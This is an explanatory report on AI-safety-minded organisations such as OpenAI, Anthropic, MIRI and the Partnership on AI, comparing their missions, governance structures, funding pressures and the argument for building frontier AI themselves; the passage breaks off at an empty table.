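# Organisations founded to make AI safe or beneficial: missions, governance and commercial incentives

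## The organisations, their origins and the legal terms needed to compare them

Over the past 25 years, and mostly since 2014, researchers, donors and companies have founded organisations whose declared purpose is artificial intelligence (AI) that is safe or benefits everyone. Some of them train AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as a company in 2021. Others only do research, publish guidance or bring companies together, as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum do. In this report, an organisation's mission is the purpose it declares in its founding documents. Many founders have also added a safeguard for the mission, such as a charity that controls the company or a trust that elects some of its directors.

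They added these devices largely because of money. It is unclear whether an organisation can bind itself to broad benefit while it depends on investors who expect a return. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who expects the real test "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". If she is right, a promise that has cost nothing so far is weak evidence either way, and the cases worth studying are those in which an organisation's purpose conflicted with its income.

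The cost of developing AI has grown far beyond what donors seem likely to cover. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, its backers had pledged $1 billion in donations, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. By 2017, the team had several promising results and knew that it needed massive computing power to build on them, as its chief executive Sam Altman recalls in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). Anthropic raised over $107 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it had by then nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, puts its revenue for the first half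 of the year at $16.3 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 27 years of revenue, though revenue had risen 1,300% in a year and commitments of this kind normally fall due over many years.

### Five kinds of organisation

What a body makes, and who pays for it, is a better guide to its position than the name it gives itself.

A nonprofit laboratory trains AI models and has no owners. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014, and Ai2's *About us* lists large open models, data and robotics among the institute's work. OpenAI was also a nonprofit laboratory until 2019. The obvious worry is whether such laboratories can keep up with commercial ones. WNYT's *AI nonprofit CEO says ‘closed nature’ of most artificial intelligence research hinders* describes an Ai2 model, Tulu 3 405B, as a rival to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models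 on several benchmarks in early 2025, but Ai2 built it on top of a model that Meta had paid to train.

Companies with a special governance structure sell products and have investors, but their founders have changed who controls the company or what its directors must pursue. Anthropic had investors from the start, announcing a first round of $124 million, led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, for what it called an AI safety and research company (Anthropic, 2021). OpenAI has belonged to this group since 2019, at first with a cap on investors' returns and since October 2025 without one. Both are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public benefit.

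In a multi-stakeholder partnership, companies, civil society groups and academics agree on non-binding guidance. The Partnership on AI is the main example. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Its money comes from foundations and corporate gifts. Corporate donors receive no dividends, but they may well hope to improve their reputations.

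An industry body is an organisation whose members are all companies in one industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI used that term for the Frontier Model Forum in their joint announcement, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of the day, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Anthropic's version of the announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), also invites other frontier developers to join. The Forum's members are therefore the firms whose safety practices it aims to improve.

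An independent research institute studies AI, or the risks from it, without selling AI products or belonging to a company that does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the oldest in this field. Because it has no product, an institute is free to reach conclusions that would force an AI laboratory to close if it acted on them. MIRI, for example, argues that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until researchers know how to make it safe. Such institutes still need donors, so they are not completely independent.

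DeepMind fits none of these groups well. It started in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with its other large AI team, Google Brain. Google DeepMind's stated purpose, to build AI "safely and responsibly", is much like the others', but it is part of an ordinary listed company.

### Where they came from

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
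| 2010 | DeepMind starts work |
| 2014 | Paul Allen founds the Allen Institute for AI |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its existence as a nonprofit; its staff start work the next month |
| September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum |
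| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, until then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founds Safe Superintelligence, a company |
| June 2025 | The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal |
| October 2025 | OpenAI turns its business into a public benefit corporation, after undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange |

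MIRI, the oldest of these organisations, was founded to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people, according to its own history. Within about three years Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had decided that nobody knew how to make such a system share human values, a problem researchers now call alignment. The institute changed course because he changed his mind, and its income seems to have had nothing to do with it, so later changes of course that look like greed may also have other causes.

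By 2015, the fear of an accident with powerful AI had spread well beyond one small institute. OpenAI wrote in its founding post that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The phrase covers both a system that its makers got wrong and a working system that people misuse.

The second danger is related to another worry of those years, that whoever built advanced AI first would hold too much power. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI's founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and they promised to encourage publication and to share any patents with the world. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) took this to be the main point, and carried a subheading about preventing a takeover by an AI superpower. A few years later, OpenAI's mission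 page combined both concerns in one sentence, promising to build safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and to spread its benefits widely. These concerns can call for different policies, since people who fear a monopoly will want the research published, including parts that others may want withheld for fear of an accident.

The companies behind the Partnership on AI had a different emphasis. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that the good AI could do depended on public engagement, transparency and ethical debate as well as on the quality of the algorithms. He did not write that the public distrusted his industry, but a forum for open discussion makes most sense as a response to distrust, or to the prospect of it. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To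 Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* noted that it was awkward for a "fiercely independent" nonprofit to depend on undisclosed sums from companies with profit motives. Public distrust is also the easiest worry to reconcile with business, because a company that sells AI has every reason to want its customers' trust, whereas taking the risk of an accident seriously might mean not selling a product at all.

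Several of the later founders had worked for OpenAI or advised it. The 2015 post lists Sutskever as research director and Bengio as an adviser. According to WGCU, Anthropic's founders left because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Some people who lost confidence in a safety-minded laboratory have therefore started another, so the field now has more laboratories to finance.

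### The legal terms

Most of these organisations have their seat in the United States, and the definitions below follow American law in simplified form.

A charity exists for a public purpose, such as scientific research or the relief of poverty, and has no owners. American charities usually register under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Partnership on AI have done. For example, a food bank that ends the year with $50,000 to spare may buy more food or save the money, but its directors may not share the surplus among themselves or give it to the donors. The food bank may also earn money, and may even own a company that runs a second-hand shop, as long as it uses what it receives from the shop for its purpose. OpenAI's founders later relied on this freedom when they set up a business under their nonprofit.

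A shareholder, unlike a donor, has a claim on the organisation. If three friends each put $10,000 into a bakery and each take a third of the shares, each is due a third of any profit the bakery pays out and has a third of the votes on who runs it. Companies can also issue shares that separate the claim to money from the votes. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a public sale of shares, ordinary Class A shares carry both, and Class N shares carry a claim to money but almost no votes. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim to money. The public therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, however many shares they buy, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out.

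The board of directors holds legal power over a company or charity. It typically hires and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the budget, but leaves daily operations to managers. Who chooses the directors therefore matters a great deal. Shareholders elect them in an ordinary company, while in many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors. At Anthropic, trustees without a financial stake elect three of seven directors and nominate a fourth, as Ortutay reports.

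Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest or for a stated purpose. An aunt who looks after a child's inheritance owes one too. A court probably won't hold her liable if she invests the money carefully and the investment fails, but it will if she lends the money to her own business on easy terms.

A charity's directors must serve the charity's purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, which can limit their choices. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duty even if they had thought him the wrong man to police a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion,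 since they must also weigh the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit in its charter. Had Twitter been one, its directors could have weighed Musk's fitness against his price, but they would not have been obliged to turn him down.

All of this concerns formal control, the legal right to decide. Effective control is the ability to make a decision hold when staff, investors or suppliers resist it. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it agreed to his return within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Charters and filings show who has formal control, but effective control usually becomes clear only in a dispute.

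Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily strategic business partners. Google, which also competes with Anthropic, bought shares in the private placement that accompanied the listing, and it is among the partners in those computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, as The Korea Times reports. A supplier in that position could delay capacity or impose tougher terms without casting a vote. An outsider would find it much harder to establish whether any supplier has done so than how many votes it has.

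## What a mission to "benefit humanity" commits an organisation to

Directors who owe a duty to a mission need to know what would count as breaching it, which depends on whether the mission states an aim, a constraint or a checkable promise. An aim is an outcome the organisation wants, such as a hospital's wish for a healthier city. A constraint is something it will not do, such as take money from tobacco companies. A checkable promise commits it to a particular action if a stated event happens, such as refunding the fee if a patient waits more than four hours. Patients can easily check whether the hospital gave the refund, but it is much harder to show that the hospital has stopped wanting a healthier city.

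### Sorting the founding texts

OpenAI's 2015 announcement consists mostly of aims, chiefly AI that benefits humanity as a whole. The founders also promised to share any patents with the world, which outsiders can check because patents are public records. Their promise to encourage publication is much harder to check, because a laboratory can encourage its researchers to publish and still withhold its most important work.

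The Charter, which OpenAI issued in 2018, has more to sort. It begins with the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to achieve this. Four groups of principles follow:

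- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI undertakes to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This is a constraint, though "unduly" leaves a lot of room. So does the undertaking to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.
- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI commits to safety research without naming an amount. It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. This stop-and-assist clause is the only checkable promise in the Charter.
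- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI states its belief that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence. That is a strategy, and it rules nothing out.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI commits to working with other institutions and to providing public goods. It describes publishing most of its research as what it does "today", and forecasts that it will publish less.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have much shorter texts, both quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The public benefit in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Both are aims, and both use the word "responsibly" in place of a constraint. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more detail under five headings, but these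 are also outcomes, such as a world in which the technical problems of AI safety are solved.

Both companies include building AI in their missions, so they would find it awkward to argue that stopping would serve those missions. OpenAI's mission uses the verb "ensure" instead, so OpenAI could in principle fulfil it without ever building AGI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, complains that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI and so loses the distinction between ensuring and building.

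The tenets of the Partnership on AI, which date from 2016, are also mostly aims. They do include a promise to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, but they set no penalty for a member that breaks it.

### The promise to stop and assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing" with another developer that is about to reach AGI first, and to help it instead, as long as that developer is "value-aligned" and cares about safety. OpenAI made this commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years.

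The trigger depends much more on how near AGI is than on how far ahead a rival is. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters expect a rival to reach AGI in 18 months and OpenAI to reach it in 24, and each is as likely to be early as late. The rival then meets the typical condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If both dates are a year later, at 30 and 36 months, the rival no longer meets it, although its lead is still six months.

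The rival must also be on course to get there first, and a forecast lead of six months leaves considerable doubt about that. If both forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months, and their errors are independent, the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of about 17 months. The rival then has about a 64% chance of arriving first. OpenAI's managers could decide to carry on because of the 36% chance that OpenAI gets there first, since the clause does not specify how sure they have to be.

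The Charter also does not specify who would make the decision. It would presumably fall to the company's board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints and can remove. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee might have a say if this counted as a safety matter, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that term. The people judging whether a rival is value-aligned would therefore be those with the most to lose if they decided it was. Anthropic is the most obvious such rival, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic, which the clause was meant to prevent.

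Deciding when AGI is near is no easier. When OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter that relays reporting by Axios. One could at least try to test whether a system meets the Charter's definition. If OpenAI's leaders may use their own judgement instead, they can also void the clause by deciding that OpenAI already has AGI, since no rival could then reach it first.

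Even if the trigger were clear, it would be unclear what OpenAI had to do. "Stop competing" might mean halting the training of new frontier models or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. The rival would have to accept the help, and competition authorities might well object to a deal in which one market leader withdraws in favour of another.

OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the clause. Its early 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. Unlike the cap, the clause survived the restructuring of October 2025, because OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter. The memorandum describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. This protection is fairly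 weak, because the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to notify the attorney general of a change to the Charter, as it must 21 days before consenting to a change in the company's mission.

OpenAI's later statements of principle leave the clause out. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* and wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI's policy agenda that June (OpenAI, 2026) repeated the five principles without mentioning the Charter. A few days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown at the frontier. A slowdown for everyone would put OpenAI at much less of a disadvantage than stopping while a rival carries on. In *People must remain in control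 of the future*, from November 2026, OpenAI argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave the field to one leader.

*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded from the April principles that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In September the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause in it, and Altman, who had promised to be transparent about changes of principle, had not announced that the clause was being dropped. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on the mission and to describe what it has done to prepare. Without an answer, the clause is best regarded as a promise that OpenAI has not withdrawn but has no visible plan to keep.

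### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission or main activities in a yearly tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from OpenAI's returns for every year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | OpenAI's wording, or what changed in it |
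|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely and evenly; openly share plans and capabilities |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about belonging to a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it used to help the world do so |
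| 2022–2023 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It cuts everything except the aim to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The word "safely" was therefore in the statement for only two tax years. Gioino (2026) wrongly reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing contained it, though all of them did mention safe AI in some form. The 2024 version does not mention safe AI, freedom from the need for financial return, or the wide and even distribution of benefits.

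OpenAI explained, in a statement Gioino quotes, that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. By this account, OpenAI changed its wording and approach to serve the same goal. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) likewise described its history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission".

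Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and is more critical of it. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, he connects it with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit company. He wrote elsewhere that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't explicitly mention it.

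The chronology partly supports OpenAI. The sentence in the 2024 filing is nearly word for word the one that opens the Charter, written six years earlier, so OpenAI did not invent it for its new investors. Ebrahim's worry about accountability also looks somewhat overstated, because the mission is legally set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the tax form. Delaware's attorney general described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI (Delaware News, 2025). The restructuring agreements also require directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, which would make little sense if the mission had nothing to do with safety.

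OpenAI's deletion of the financial phrase is harder to explain away, though the phrase had become doubtful long before. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and promised Microsoft a share of its future profits in return for $1 billion. In its tax filings for 2019 to 2023, OpenAI still described its work as unconstrained by a need for financial return. One could argue that only the subsidiary, not the charity, had to earn money. But OpenAI raised billions from an investor that expected a profit while the phrase was still in its filings.

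### The retreat from openness

OpenAI's early promise to share its work raised a similar problem, except that here there were both safety and commercial reasons to break it. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was publicly announced, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founders Elon Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it acceptable to keep the science private because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware might use published work to build something unsafe. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the emails in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission.

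The emails weaken the idea that OpenAI made its promise in good faith and learned only later that the promise was unwise. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI still said it wanted to share plans and capabilities openly, when its research director already expected the sharing to end. However, it said it wanted to share "along the way", which is compatible with stopping near the end, and in 2018 it stated publicly in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

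OpenAI's Charter gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full one in November. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, and the GPT-4 technical report cited competition as well as safety. OpenAI has since released some models for anyone to download, for example in August 2025, but not its most capable ones.

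Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety and competition each contributed to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, since both are reasons for secrecy, but the details it withheld give some indication. People who want to misuse a chatbot need access to it, and OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4. Details of the model's size and training are mainly useful to people who want to build a competing model, although some of them might be reckless, as Sutskever feared. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", yet OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Competition probably explains a good part of the difference.

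### Whether so broad a mission excludes anything

Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity and all resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. This may be overstated, but the underlying objection is serious. If a company can reconcile its mission with every decision it might take, the mission does not commit it to anything. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered military use of its AI in February 2026, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War at the end of the same month. The two companies have almost the same mission, and each could defend its choice as good for humanity.

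Pursuing revenue is just as easy to defend under the one-sentence mission. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a December 2026 memo in which Brockman told staff that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business metric, and that OpenAI would sometimes build new capabilities for customers who could pay before bringing them to everyone. He argued that the income helps make these capabilities cheaper and more widely available, and he may be right. But a critic who disagrees can't point to anything in the mission that he has clearly breached. Under the older wording, the critic could at least have asked how a laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" came to make revenue its main measure.

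Defenders of a broad mission can reply that nobody in 2015 knew enough to write good rules for 2026. Altman makes this argument when he writes that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more. Openness is the best example. If the founders had committed to publishing everything, they would later have had to release models they believed to be dangerous. Their fear may have been wrong about GPT-2, but it could be right about a model that helps people create a new pathogen. A broad mission lets directors weigh such dangers when they arise.

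This is a good defence of a broad aim, but a weaker defence of leaving out checkable promises. The stop-and-assist clause, with its "typical" trigger and case-by-case agreements, already left plenty of room for judgement, so OpenAI would lose little by confirming it. The defence also depends on people using that judgement well. Sarah Kreps, whom Ortutay interviewed about Anthropic, describes Silicon Valley as a bubble in which people really think their work is for the good of humanity. She suggests that someone there might not even ask the right questions about public benefit. If so, sincerity is a weak safeguard, and a broad mission needs judges from outside the bubble who can overrule the company.

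## The argument that safety-minded groups must build advanced AI themselves, and what it costs

OpenAI and Anthropic would have less need of outside judges if they left the technology they worry about to others. Their founders had an argument for building it themselves, and it has four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever any single group decides.
2. How safe that AI is depends on who builds it.
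3. Safety research, and influence over the rest of the industry, require work on the most capable models.
4. A careful developer at the frontier does more good than harm.

Sam Altman made the first half of this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the second half.

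### Whether AI will come anyway

The argument that advanced AI is inevitable rests largely on cost. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that more computation made models predictably better. Yet training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. If the potential gains are so large at that price, many companies and governments can afford to train such models, and one group's decision to abstain won't change much.

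Critics can accept that advanced AI will arrive anyway and still reject the conclusion that safety-minded groups must build it, because those groups may affect when it arrives. If researchers need 20 years to learn how to control such systems, it matters a great deal whether they get 10 or 20. The people who call AI inevitable also run some of the few laboratories that could delay it. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, writing that it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated.

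The usual reply is that a laboratory would gain no time by slowing down alone, since its rivals would carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic took this position in the filing for its share sale, and reads the filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position is reasonable for a company with rivals close behind it, but it is a much weaker reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when Google was well ahead and the founders were deciding whether to give it another competitor.

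### Whether the builder matters

How much it matters who builds advanced AI depends on how hard it is to make safe. Anthropic distinguishes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, so almost any competent developer can avoid a catastrophic failure. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much cleverer than people, so a careful developer fails as badly as a careless one. A developer's care matters most in the intermediate scenario, where safety is possible but takes a lot of work.

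Anthropic says that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to sound the alarm. It also warns that such a scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A careful developer could therefore keep building AI for years in good faith, wrongly believing it was in the optimistic scenario.

OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about power as about accidents. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world. In September 2017, after less than two years of working with Musk, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but that the terms he wanted for a new company would let him become a dictator himself. If the founders could not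 agree on which of them to trust, outsiders have little hope of picking the right builder by character, which strengthens the case for legal safeguards.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gives four reasons why small models won't do:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods need a capable model to work at all. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of written principles.
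- Researchers have to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

*The Checklist*, an essay written from Anthropic's point of view, treats keeping up with the frontier as part of the safety plan, because a shortage of computing power or a botched training run could leave the company unable to do the research.

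These are good reasons for having access to large models but weaker reasons for owning them, because a company can let outsiders in. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic has agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company, and that OpenAI has since agreed to a form of this. But outsiders need the company's permission, and probably can't retrain a frontier model to try out an idea. Anthropic also argues that someone has to build the latest safety research into real systems quickly, which is hard to do from outside.

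Safety research can also make a model easier to sell, which is a more awkward problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether this "really" was safety research, given its economic value, and maintains that it was. Both sides may be right, because a chatbot that does what people ask is safer in some respects and also a much better product. A laboratory that sets out to do safety research can therefore speed up its competitors and itself.

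### Whether one more laboratory does more good than harm

The main objection to the argument is that each new laboratory speeds up the race. It competes for the same researchers and chips, and its successes show competitors what is possible. OpenAI began competing on pay the day it was announced. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer even more, warning that DeepMind would otherwise beat them.

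Some simple arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if an ordinary developer reaches advanced AI first, and *c* the lower chance if the careful one does. Let *p* be the careful developer's chance of being first, and *d* the risk that its entry adds, whoever wins, by making everyone hurry. Entry then lowers the total risk only if

*p* × (*r* − *c*) > *d*.

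Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 20%, *c* is 12% and *p* is one in four. The gain is two percentage points, so the new laboratory does harm if the extra haste adds more than two points of risk. If competitors copy its safety practices, the laboratory reduces the risk even when it loses, and that reduction counts towards the gain. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators is a small example.

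Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula implies that the argument gets weaker each time someone acts on it successfully, a consequence the founders seldom discuss. If the leading laboratory is already careful, *r* is close to *c*, and a second careful laboratory gains little by beating it.

Anthropic's founders therefore had to believe that they would be considerably more careful than OpenAI. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group, according to EA Crux Project's *Anthropic*. The founders reasoned much as Altman had in 2015, but OpenAI was now one of the developers they did not want to leave in the lead. The company wrote in 2023 that a major reason for its existence was that frontier safety research needs an institution that can both work with large models and prioritise safety.

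The same people's work is also the best evidence for the race objection. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size, data and computation grow. They then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. These results gave every well-funded competitor a good reason to spend money on larger models.

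Anthropic showed restraint at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, deploying Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. It also generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable. The delay in deploying Claude hurt Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured the market.

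The restraint is harder to see now that Anthropic is a leader. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, and the two were in a price war, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The defence that one more company adds little speed to an already fast race was plausible in 2021, but it is difficult to make for the company with the higher revenue of the two. Anthropic has probably sped up the race, and it is still unclear whether its influence on other companies' safety practices makes up for that.

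### From computing power to investors

Acting on the frontier argument is also expensive, as Sutskever explained to Musk in June 2017. Until recently, a large cluster of chips had only let a laboratory run more experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. But engineers had learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) in a single experiment about 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, so the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

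A month later he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best results every year and to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". These aims are hard to reconcile with Brockman's assurance six months later that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a race to finish first.

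Donors could pay for 5,000 GPUs, but not for what OpenAI needed later. The $1 billion pledge of 2015 was partly for appearances. Musk had advised against announcing $100 million because it would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's account that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. With either figure, donations totalled roughly $130 million, about 13% of the pledge.

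Brockman reported in January 2018 that the wealthy people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". The same people would provide far more money if they could expect it back, so the obstacle was neither a lack of funds nor a lack of belief in AGI. Musk was more pessimistic that December, writing that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

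OpenAI's founders considered other ways to fund the work. One was selling a digital currency, which Musk refused to support because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Musk suggested merging OpenAI with Tesla, which would have brought a budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. The last step in Brockman's July 2017 plan was a government project, with question marks in place of a date. OpenAI took on investors in 2019 and capped their profits.

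Donations had not made OpenAI independent either, because a laboratory with one dominant donor is about as exposed as a company with one dominant shareholder. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld his funding during the negotiations over a for-profit company in late 2017, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

The prospect of profit also affected OpenAI's founders before there were any outside shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk in September 2017 that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they had not objected earlier to his demand for control. The admission is unflattering to OpenAI, although OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, so the selection as a whole may favour it.

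By 2026 the sums had exceeded even Musk's estimate. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes its figures for Anthropic's listing from the company's final prospectus.

| Date | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
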